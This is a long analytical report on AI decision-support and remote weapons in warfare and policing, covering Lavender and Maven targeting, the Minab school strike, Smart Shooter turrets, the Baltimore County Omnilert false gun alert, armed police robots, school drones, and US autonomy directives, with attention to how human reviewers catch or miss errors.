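The Israeli military rejected this account. In *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom the military may attack. It said that it had no AI system that identified terrorists or tried to predict whether someone was one, and that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

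The denial of any predictive system is hard to reconcile with the conference presentation, in which the head of data science at Unit 8200 described using machine learning to find "new terrorists", though he did not name Lavender. The statement about directives is easier to believe, but officers under pressure may not have followed them. +972's sources are anonymous, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully verify such claims without access to the systems.

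The Post's investigation, which drew on more than a dozen people, reported that vetting took from three minutes to five hours for targets from Lavender or the Gospel, a related system that proposes buildings and other sites. At the start of the war, the military cut the number of pieces of human intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction from two to one. According to the NZ Herald text, at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all.

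Kahn and colleagues conclude from this investigation that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. They have good reason to stress the commanders' role, but the investigation does not rule out very short reviews. Most vetting could have taken between three minutes and five hours even if reviews of junior targets in the worst weeks took the 20 seconds that B. described.

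The two explanations are also compatible. Commanders who accept a 10% error rate in advance have little reason to have officers carefully review each name. One of +972's sources defended this reasoning, saying that a junior militant did not justify an officer's time and that the army had to accept the margin of error.

### Lowering the threshold

B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold because their superiors were shouting for more. The accuracy found in the hand-checked sample might not hold at that lower threshold, as these invented figures illustrate.

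| Rating | People marked | Militants | Wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Between 80 and 90 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Everyone above 80 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 6,000 |

Moving the threshold from 90 to 80 doubles the list and multiplies the errors by six. Of the people above the old threshold, 90% are still militants, but half of the newly added people are not. A reviewer who handles one name at a time may not notice the change unless the screen shows the rating and how often people with that rating have turned out to be militants.

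An analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, but senior commanders could not tell from the reports they received whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A former senior official quoted by the NZ Herald doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew.

Commanders also decided how many civilians an attack could kill. +972's sources said the limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20 in the first weeks, but the military said it assessed each strike individually. A soldier told the Post that his unit had estimated whether people were still living in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts divided the number of phones connecting to a nearby tower by the district's estimated population. If the result was 25% or less, the display showed a green light, and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

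Suppose 1,000 people normally live in a district and 600 are still there. If half of the 600 are children without phones, and a third of the adults' phones have no power, the tower detects 200 phones. The display then shows 20% occupancy and a green light, although 60% of the residents are at home. It does not show the assumptions behind the estimate, which a commander would most need to question. The soldier said telephoning residents would have been slower but more accurate.

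### Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps

Maven covers more of the targeting process than Lavender. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it through a series of exercises. Maven collects satellite images and other sensor data, and its computer-vision software highlights images for an intelligence analyst to review. The analyst's findings go to the people who choose targets, then up the chain of command for approval, then to a unit that fires. Analysts later use the same system to record the damage.

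Maven also changes what it displays according to a user's role and security clearance. This lets allies work on one system without seeing each other's secrets, but the officer who approves a target may not see everything the analyst saw.

In these exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq with the support of more than 2,000 staff. Kahn and colleagues write that the corps also cut the time needed by a factor of 100. By 2024 the corps could complete what it called a "target pass" in under one minute, according to C4ISRNET. Army leaders hope Maven will eventually help units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject targets.

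Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since, and an overall accuracy figure does not separate missed targets from false alarms. Still, the gap at that time was a good reason for analysts to look at the images themselves.

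Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed the algorithms getting worse as the weather changed, and had worked with the developers to improve them. An analyst can spot that kind of failure because the label doesn't match the picture on the screen, but it is much harder to notice that a clear picture with a plausible label is ten years old.

### A thousand targets in a day

General Michael Kurilla, who had championed the corps' early work on AI, then took over US Central Command and introduced elements of Maven there, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Central Command later ran the US side of the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

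Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises a talk in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how the system combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and suggested munitions and lines of attack. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was part of the system. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a more limited role, in which Claude did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

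Reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours means reviewing one every 86 seconds. The next table also shows the average time per target if 20 reviewers worked in parallel without a break.

| Pace | One reviewer | 20 reviewers in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions in one hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

A reviewer can compare two satellite photographs in 29 minutes, but probably not in 72 seconds. But the figure of 20 people comes from the corps' exercises, not the war, and keeping 20 people at their desks around the clock would take about 60 people working eight-hour shifts. If two people had to review every target in turn, each would have half as much time.

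Targets vetted beforehand would change the calculation much more. If the file for a naval base or a bunker is already complete, it needs only a brief final check on the day. Some of the first day's targets were probably vetted this way. Preparing files early gives reviewers more time, but the evidence is older when the missile is launched.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. Just Security reports that Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the compound three times. After the first strike, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second strike hit. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilians dead, many of them children, and The Decoder gives a later estimate of 120 children killed.

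The school building had once been part of a neighbouring military base. A fence went up between the two between 2013 and 2016, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, and the school's colourful murals had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years. The US military's records still labelled the building as part of the base. Just Security reports that officers at Central Command created the strike coordinates from this old Defense Intelligence Agency data without checking it against recent images.

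Press reports describe two further failures. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, says that an analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike and wrote a note, but the people preparing the strike missed it, and the relevant computer systems did not share data. In July, three people told CNN that officials had ignored, for the sake of "expediency", repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says these warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

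None of this clearly points to a fault in the AI. Officials told the New York Times in March that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and Semafor's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). But critics quoted by the Arms Control Association argue that relying too much on AI led to targeting errors in the war.

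Palantir's statement is consistent with an error that began in an intelligence database. But software that works as its makers intended can still pass on an old label quickly, without showing how old it is. Judging Maven's role would require investigators to publish what its users saw.

The Pentagon has not released those findings. It opened a formal investigation in March and interviewed service members, but had still not published the results in July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded their release that month, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that the Pentagon had not accepted responsibility five months after the strike. Newsweek found the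 results still unreleased on 26 November.

### Whether a screen could have shown the error

Semafor reports that reviewers working from outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photographs. But CNN's sources describe alerts about outdated information. Both accounts could be right if the alerts were shown to the people who prepared the target file, while later reviewers received only the finished file.

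In that case, more approvals would have added little protection, because the intelligence agency's label, Central Command's coordinates and the reviewer's file all came from one old record. Their agreement was no more independent than that of the two Patriot batteries in 2003. A reviewer could have read the whole file correctly and still approved a strike on a school.

A better screen could have shown, next to the approval button, the date someone last confirmed what the building was. Unlike the general warning about the delayed map in Bryant and Smith's experiment, a date on each target would show the reviewer which ones to check.

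An alert alone might not have been enough. If several hundred files carried the same warning, a reviewer with 86 seconds for each would soon learn to dismiss it. The system could instead block an old file from being sent for approval until someone attached a recent image. Commanders could still override the block for an urgent threat, but they would have to do so deliberately and sign their names.

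The checking did not have to delay the war. If comparing two images took ten minutes per site, 20 people could check 1,000 sites in a little over eight hours. The attackers chose the day, and a school building does not move, so staff could have done this in the preceding week. The comparison would not always have shown what a building was for, but a new wall, a separate entrance and murals were good reasons to find out.

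Software might also have helped here. The Post reports that Israeli soldiers used image recognition to find tiny changes in years of satellite footage that could indicate a buried rocket launcher or a new tunnel. The same technique could look for changes suggesting that an old target has become a civilian building. This is one of the more promising uses of AI in targeting, and an army misses it if it uses the technique only to add targets.

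### The Washington hearing and British plans

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that she doubted whether someone supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time to stop it. She said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person making the final decision often lacked the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

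Oliverio notes that the Pentagon's 2023 directive, now under review, already requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive addresses only part of Mysyshyn's warning, which also concerned decision-support software. Oliverio adds that the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its work around what AI can do.

Defenders of faster targeting argue more convincingly that people working without such software also make mistakes. Probasco describes the manual process as inefficient and prone to error, and the Israeli military told the Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. Blaise Misztal, of a pro-Israel policy institute in Washington, argued that finding enemy weapons faster shortens a war and so saves lives. His argument is plausible for a rocket launcher about to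 fire, but much weaker for a family home or a fixed building, where the attacker usually loses little by checking for another hour. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military who supports using AI, told the Post that AI had transformed the pace of targeting but probably not the quality.

Britain has its own plans for autonomous targeting. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control, civilian casualties and the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. If the British military does not find out whom its strikes have killed, it will not know how many of the targets its reviewers approved were wrong, or which kinds of mistake they should look for. The Israeli army, by contrast, had a rough error rate for Lavender because staff had checked a sample by hand.

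## Remote turrets, drones and gun detectors in policing

Police forces, and soldiers doing police work, now use some of the same tools as armies, including remotely operated guns, drones and software for detecting weapons in video, but under much stricter rules on force. The laws of armed conflict usually let a soldier attack someone for being an enemy fighter, even if that person poses no immediate danger, whereas a police officer needs a reason to use force based on what a particular person is doing.

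In policing, the operator has to check more than whether the system has labelled a target correctly. Correctly recognising an enemy tank in a war provides much of the justification for attacking it. But a correct label of "armed person" does little to justify police force, because the person might be a plain-clothes officer, someone carrying a gun legally, or an attacker who is about to surrender.

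### When police may use force

The main international standard is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which also covers soldiers who exercise police powers. Officers should try non-violent means first, as far as possible. They may fire at someone only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or in a few similarly grave situations, and only if milder means would not be enough. They may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Before firing, they should identify themselves, give a clear warning and allow time for the person to respond, unless that would be dangerous or pointless.

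| What an officer has to establish | What a correct "armed person" label adds |
|---|---|
| The person threatens someone's life or safety | They have a weapon, but the label does not show what they are doing with it |
| The threat is imminent | Very little |
| Milder means would not work | Very little, since this depends on distance, cover and whether the person will talk |
| The person has had a warning, if one was possible | Nothing |

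The Basic Principles are not a treaty, but many of their key rules are widely regarded as binding, according to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*. National laws can still be more permissive. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called for a concerted effort to bring these laws into line.

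Sponge-tipped bullets, tear gas and Tasers are "less-lethal" weapons: they are less likely to kill than a firearm, but sometimes do. They are meant to give officers a choice of force when shooting someone would be unlawful. *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2020), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), sets out how to use them. Force has to be lawful, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory, and officers should plan operations to reduce the need for it. With rubber or sponge rounds, they should generally aim at the legs or lower abdomen of a violent individual, and only when that person is about to injure someone. An operator therefore has to judge one person's behaviour, even in a crowd where many people are throwing stones.

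### The turret in Hebron

In 2022 the Israeli army mounted a remotely operated turret above a roadblock on Shuhada Street in Hebron, a city in the occupied West Bank where soldiers and Palestinian residents often clash. The Israeli company Smart Shooter built it. AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, a repost of a Haaretz article, reports that the turret could fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. The army said it would use only sponge-tipped bullets during the pilot stage, and no live ammunition.

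The army also put two turrets on a guard tower above the Al Arub refugee camp, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022). Soldiers inside the tower watch through a camera, select a target and press a button to fire. Smart Shooter's chief executive, Michal Mor, said a person always chooses the target and the munition. The soldier can pick one person in a crowd and lock the gun on to a particular part of the body. Software then calculates the shot from the distance, wind and other factors.

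By that account the turret works much like a lock-on drone. *Israel deploys AI-powered robot guns that can track targets* (Min, 2022) quotes a different description from Kamal Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old who lives in the camp, who said a soldier "presses a button or something and it fires by itself". The two descriptions are compatible, because someone in the street sees only a barrel that turns and fires. They cannot tell whether a soldier has singled them out, or what they would have to do to make it stop.

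Residents of Al Arub also said the turrets fired without warning. A soldier at a barrier can shout at someone and see whether they have heard, but a soldier in a tower would need a loudspeaker and a picture clear enough to tell whether the person had understood.

Mor told Min that once the soldier had locked on, no bystander could be hit. This is an exaggeration even for sponge-tipped bullets, since a round can miss or someone can step in front of it. The claim makes no sense for tear gas, because gas spreads, and an operator who picks out the right stone-thrower can still gas a family indoors. A shopkeeper in Al Arub said people there knew not to open a door or window.

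The army argued that the turret reduces the risk to soldiers, makes their actions easier to supervise and lets them aim at "less sensitive" parts of the body. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper at a Washington think tank, thought that better aim and a lack of emotion could reduce violence. This is plausible, because a frightened soldier facing a crowd may shoot too early, while one behind a screen can wait.

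However, a soldier who is safe has less reason to shoot. Someone throwing stones at an armoured tower is hardly threatening the operator inside, who would need to be protecting someone else to have a reason to shoot. Operators may sometimes be doing so. Abu Hishesh described almost nightly clashes in which soldiers entered the camp on foot while the turret fired gas up and down the hill. The operator then has to judge from the video whether a particular person endangers those soldiers, and the tracking software does not help with that.

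Issa Amro, a human rights activist in Hebron, feared that someone might misuse or hack the turret, and that any failure could affect hundreds of passers-by. He also objected to the army testing a company's product on people who had no say. Dror Sadot of the Israeli rights group B'Tselem pointed out that sponge-tipped bullets can cause extreme pain and even death. Omar Shakir of Human Rights Watch said the technology removed some of the human judgement that policing requires.

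Shakir's objection is hard to assess. The soldier still makes the decision, but has a narrower view than someone on the street and cannot talk to people. On the other hand, a tower camera may show a crowd better than a soldier could see it from the ground. Testing either side's claims would require knowing how many people the turrets have hit and why the operators chose them, but there seems to be no public record of either.

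Another worry is that the army could later change the ammunition or give the software more to do. Haaretz reported that Israel already had a remote system for live fire in Gaza. Smart Shooter also makes the Smash Hopper, a remote weapon station that holds an assault rifle. Company sources told Janes (2020) that only its operator could fire it. Smart Shooter's *SMASH HOPPER 5000* (2026) lists automatic target detection and a choice of "Automatic & Manual" engagement. "Automatic" may mean only that the computer times the shot, and the turret in Hebron may be a different model. Still, a buyer would need to know what the automatic setting does before relying on the promise that a person always decides.

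### A sight that times the shot

Smart Shooter's rifle sights use a similar method. According to the company's *SMASH 3000* (2026), the shooter aims, the sight suggests a target, and the shooter presses a button to lock on to it and then squeezes the trigger. According to We Are The Mighty, a US military website, the shooter holds the trigger back while the computer calculates the shot, and the computer fires the rifle when the barrel is correctly lined up. Asia Times notes that a shooter who needs to fire faster can do so without the lock.

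Smart Shooter's sample results are for first shots at a moving target 100 metres away, fired by people standing without support. Trainees and experienced shooters both hit the target 80% of the time with the company's sight. With an ordinary red-dot sight, one group hit it 20% of the time and the other 0%. These figures are closer to advertising than to a test, because Smart Shooter does not give the number of shots or shooters.

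Army Recognition, a defence news site, lists police among the intended users. Smart Shooter's website gives the example of a criminal hiding behind a hostage, where the computer makes the "split-second decision on the optimum moment to fire". A more accurate first shot would benefit the hostage. But the computer calculates only whether the bullet will hit, and an officer also has to decide whether the shot is still necessary.

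Suppose an officer locks on to a man with a knife and holds the trigger, and the computer takes one second to find a good moment to fire. After 0.8 seconds the man drops the knife. The officer has a fifth of a second to see this and release the trigger, which is less time than most people need to react. Someone firing an ordinary rifle can also be too late to stop, but knows when the shot will come. A security source who had used the sight told Asia Times that "you do not know when it will actually fire."

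The delay would often be much shorter and so matter less. It hardly matters against small drones, one of the sight's main uses, because a drone cannot surrender during the delay. Police who want to use the sight against people should find out how long the delay typically lasts and how quickly releasing the trigger cancels the shot.

### A false gun alarm in Baltimore County

Omnilert's Gun Detect is software that searches the video from a school's existing security cameras for objects that look like guns. It cannot use force, but an alert can bring armed police to a particular person, so the people who review the alerts have much the same task as an operator approving a target.

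On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice when gun-detection software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. The Baltimore Banner reports that Maryland's inspector general for education attributed the alert to the position and angle of his hand, not just the crisp packet. The item stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket. According to a lawsuit described in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the software put the probability of a gun at 90%.

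Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the alert and passed it on. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) covers the next part of the timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The school district receives the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
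| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Omnilert's staff had missed the mistake, but three other reviewers caught it within two minutes. Under the district's procedure, the matter should have ended there, because only the safety office was supposed to call the police. Principals received the alerts only for their information.

The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. State investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the separate message cancelling the alert. The principal reported trying to contact the safety staff and noticing the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had cleared the grounds by then.

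The lawsuit alleges that the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the original alert. If so, that helps explain why nobody further along stopped the response, since a screenshot shows the suspected gun but not any later change in the alert's status. Five people in the school system and ten in the police department had received the notification, and any of them could have passed on an outdated alert the same way.

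Allen told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the crisp packet. The other three teenagers say in the lawsuit that officers handcuffed and searched them too.

Seventeen minutes passed between the cancellation and the first officer's arrival, far longer than the Patriot crew had in 2003, so lack of time does not explain this mistake. One phone call to the safety office could have settled the matter. As in the Minab strike, someone had noticed the problem, but the information did not reach the people who acted.

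The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district over two years, fewer than 1% required calling the police. Matthews rightly points out that the rest were not all mistakes, since some involved replica guns or objects worth a closer look. Even so, a principal who sees "90%" on an alert could easily think the police are needed, when they rarely are.

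The 96% is also encouraging in one way, since it suggests that reviewers can reject most of this software's false flags, probably because many of them look harmless to a person. Allen's case was harder because the picture could also mislead people, as could pictures of the falsely flagged vehicles in the earlier calculation.

According to The Independent, the county's schools superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert for people to check. That is a fair defence of the first two minutes, but it does not cover how the system delivered its alerts and cancellations, which was also part of the program.

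Allen is Black, and his family suspected racial bias. The inspector general found none, reasoning that the software analyzes only objects, not race. This does not rule out bias, because software that does not use race can still make more mistakes with some groups than others, for example if it handles dark skin poorly in low light. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would be a better test. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have reported a group of white students, which testing the software could not answer.

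The district retrained its administrators in November 2025. The inspector general could not verify that the original training had taken place, because there were no attendance logs. He recommended that staff view every alert in the Omnilert app instead of in text messages, and that the district reconsider how many people receive the alerts. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, he also found that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

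Allen and the three other students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials on 17 November 2026. They allege that officials adopted the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). They want damages and an order barring the county from using Omnilert until it has proper procedures. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, recommends in *Omnilert Litigation* that dispatchers check whether an alert is still active before sending anyone, and tell officers when a call began with an AI alert.

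Both steps seem sensible and cheap. Having the system write "cancelled" across the image itself is a simple change that could also help, because the word would still be there when someone enlarged the picture or took a screenshot.

Gun detectors can also miss real guns. A student injured in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert because its software allegedly failed to detect the attacker's handgun. A school that makes its detector less sensitive to avoid false alarms will miss more guns. Better handling of canceled alerts prevents harm from false alarms without making the software less likely to detect a weapon.

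### Armed robots in San Francisco

In July 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with an explosive charge carried by a bomb-disposal robot. He had shot dead five officers, and hours of negotiation had failed. It was apparently the first time American police had killed someone with a robot.

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, considered a similar use in 2022 when it reviewed the police department's military-style equipment. The department had about a dozen working robots, used mostly to handle bombs and inspect dangerous places. On 29 November the board voted 8–3 to let police use them to kill when lives were in imminent danger and no other option would do. Only a few senior officers could authorise this. The department said it had no plans to put guns on the robots but might fit them with explosives. After a week of protests, the board temporarily prohibited lethal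 use and sent the question back to a committee.

Officers would have chosen the person, driven the robot by remote control and set off the charge, so the machines that news headlines often called killer robots did not select targets themselves. Much of the case for them was officer safety, since a robot can approach a barricaded gunman when an officer who tried it might be shot.

The Dallas police had little doubt about who the gunman was or what he had done, so a better identification display would have made no difference. The harder question was whether they still had to kill him. He had said he wanted to kill more officers, but he was cornered. Supporters of using the robot could argue that waiting exposed officers and others to more danger, and opponents that a robot able to carry a bomb could also have carried a camera, a telephone or tear gas.

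Officers at a safe distance can spend longer negotiating, but they may also find it easier to choose an explosive when nobody has to go near the suspect. San Francisco's conditions partly addressed this risk by requiring a senior decision-maker and a finding that other options would not work. An explosive is still a poor tool for a situation that may change in seconds, because officers cannot reduce its force and it can injure anyone close by.

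### Drones for stopping school attackers

Police have already used drones to deliver less-lethal force. The international rights organisations INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights report that Israeli police first used a drone to drop tear gas on Israeli citizens in 2022, at a protest in the Negev. They also cite a UN inquiry into the 2018 protests in Gaza, which found that a drone had dropped gas on a field hospital clearly marked with medical insignia. It is unclear whether the operator missed the markings or ignored them.

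In June 2022, Axon, the American company that makes the Taser, proposed placing small Taser drones in schools. Nine days earlier, a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, where police waited 77 minutes before confronting him. Axon's founder, Rick Smith, said the drones could disable an attacker in under a minute. A human operator would choose the target and fire.

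Axon's ethics board had recently voted 8–4 against even a limited police trial of the drones. After the company announced the school plan anyway, nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Those who resigned objected partly because the drones would need constant surveillance inside schools, and they doubted that the drones would do much to stop mass shootings.

Since 2025 another American company, Campus Guardian Angel, has sold drones that are stored in boxes inside a school. When a staff member raises the alarm, pilots at a remote centre fly the drones towards the attacker, using the school's cameras and a map of the building. The drones can sound a siren, flash a bright light, spray a pepper irritant or fly into the person. The company says they can reach an attacker in about 15 seconds. The pilot selects the target, as the operator would have with Axon's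 drone.

Supporters have a good argument about speed, because police usually take minutes to arrive at a school and a gunman can kill many people in that time. Pilots also risk only a drone, so they can fly close enough to see what someone is holding before deciding what to do. Uvalde is a less clear example, because officers were in the building within minutes and the long delay came from their decisions not to act. Drone pilots who had to wait for the same commanders' permission might have been just as slow.

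If the pilot can see someone shooting, that conduct is itself very strong evidence for using force. The decision is much harder when the pilot finds someone standing in a corridor with a gun, who could be the attacker, a plain-clothes officer or, in states that allow it, an armed teacher. A live list of officers inside the building would help, as would a way to speak to the person through the drone. Pepper irritant can also affect pupils hiding nearby, though a mistake with it would usually do much less harm than a mistake with a gun.

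A school could make this riskier by connecting a gun detector directly to the drones. In Baltimore County, people needed up to two minutes to cancel the false alert. A drone launched immediately would have reached Allen in 15 seconds, well before they finished. The pilot would have had to recognise the mistake alone, from a moving camera, after software had reported a gun. It would be safer to launch the drone at once but have the pilot hold back until the person did something threatening, since a few seconds of watching Allen eat crisps would probably have been enough to reveal the mistake.

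## What military rules and the laws of war require

American policy sets standards for a weapon's design, testing and crew before the weapon enters service, while the laws of war apply to each attack. Governments have also discussed international rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years.

Many of these rules use words such as "appropriate" and "feasible", which makes it hard to tell whether anyone has complied. One way to test a rule is to ask whether an inspector could detect a violation by looking at the operator's screen, reading the system's logs or watching trials. If not, compliance depends on the good faith of the people the rule governs.

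### Human judgement without a "human in the loop"

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. A commander can also exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on.

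According to Just Security, the directive does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. However, its text does not ban such weapons, and it sets out which officials must approve them.

American diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the surroundings. That is reasonable, since a gun firing at missiles over open sea needs less human checking than a drone over a town. But an inspector could not check whether the level was "appropriate" until someone had set a specific rule for a particular weapon, such as a minimum time for the operator to veto an attack.

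### What the screen has to show

The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by clearly showing which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will. It must also provide "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The example about dividing up the actions was not in the 2012 version. It fits Hawley's account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, in which an officer told crews to ready their launchers without realising that the batteries would then fire by themselves.

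These requirements cover what the machine is doing, but not the evidence behind a hostile label, the age of that evidence or how often similar labels have been wrong. Another clause requires data sources to be transparent to, and auditable by, "relevant personnel", who could be engineers or investigators rather than the person about to fire. A display could meet the interface rules and still give that person no way to recognise an airliner.

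| Requirement | How an inspector could test it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The screen separates the operator's actions from the system's | Pause an exercise and ask the crew what will happen if they do nothing | They may not know what the target is |
| The screen gives feedback on system status | Disconnect a sensor and see whether the crew notice | They may miss a wrong label from a working sensor |
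| The crew can switch functions off | Time them as they stop an engagement | They may not realise that they should stop it |
| The armed service certifies that operators have had training | Check the certificates | The operators may never have seen the system fail |

### Training and testing

The armed services must also ensure operators understand a system's limitations in realistic conditions. The current rule would bar the Army from omitting known misclassifications from its training, as it did with Patriot before 2003.

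Certificates are weak evidence that a crew can catch mistakes. An inspector would learn more from a trial in which examiners insert wrong labels and omit threats, then count how many of these errors the crew notices. The directive does not prescribe such a trial or set a pass mark. It assigns a senior official to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but contains no figures.

Testing must be realistic and include enemies who adapt. After a weapon's initial operational tests, developers must check that later changes have not weakened its critical safety features. The services must also watch for changes in the operating environment that require more testing. An inspector could easily check part of this by comparing the software version on the weapon with the version in the latest test report.

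The directive also requires weapons to be quick to reprogram, so that developers can correct unwanted behaviour. Reprogramming quickly may conflict with testing carefully, especially if crews retrain a drone's software within a day, as Scaleout hopes to do. Automated tests could help, but they can only check for failures that someone has thought of.

### When the link fails

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive said that an uncrewed semi-autonomous system that lost contact must not select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already chosen. An inspector could test this by jamming a drone on a range, placing an unselected vehicle in its path and watching whether it attacked.

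That sentence is missing from the 2023 text. A more general rule requires every weapon to complete its attacks within time, area and other limits that match the commander's and operator's intentions, or else to break off or get further input from the operator. A drone without a link cannot get further input, so it must break off once it can no longer stay within the limits. But if the commander intended an hour-long search over a wide area, the drone could keep searching without contact and still comply. The inspector would need a written record of the limits, made before launch.

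The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still restricts it to targets that an operator has selected. If developers add a mode in which a jammed drone chooses its own targets, the drone becomes partly autonomous and will normally need senior approval. The change since 2012 therefore matters less than it first appears, although a limit once set by a design rule now depends largely on who gives permission.

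### Weapons that escape senior review

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. They check, among other things, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that its interface has worked in demonstrations. The following do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
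- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against urgent or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects;
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

The exemption for defending crews and bases reflects the argument about speed. It would probably cover Patriot and Phalanx, so a battery like the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 could enter service without the three officials reviewing it. The ordinary rules on interfaces, training and testing would still apply.

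The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels is newer and harder to justify. A navy that loses a drone boat may lose only equipment, but a supervised weapon that mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker could kill the people aboard. Under the exemption, the officials who might raise this risk do not have to see the design.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. In 2012 the Pentagon expressly excluded the legal review from such waivers. The 2023 waiver clause doesn't include that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

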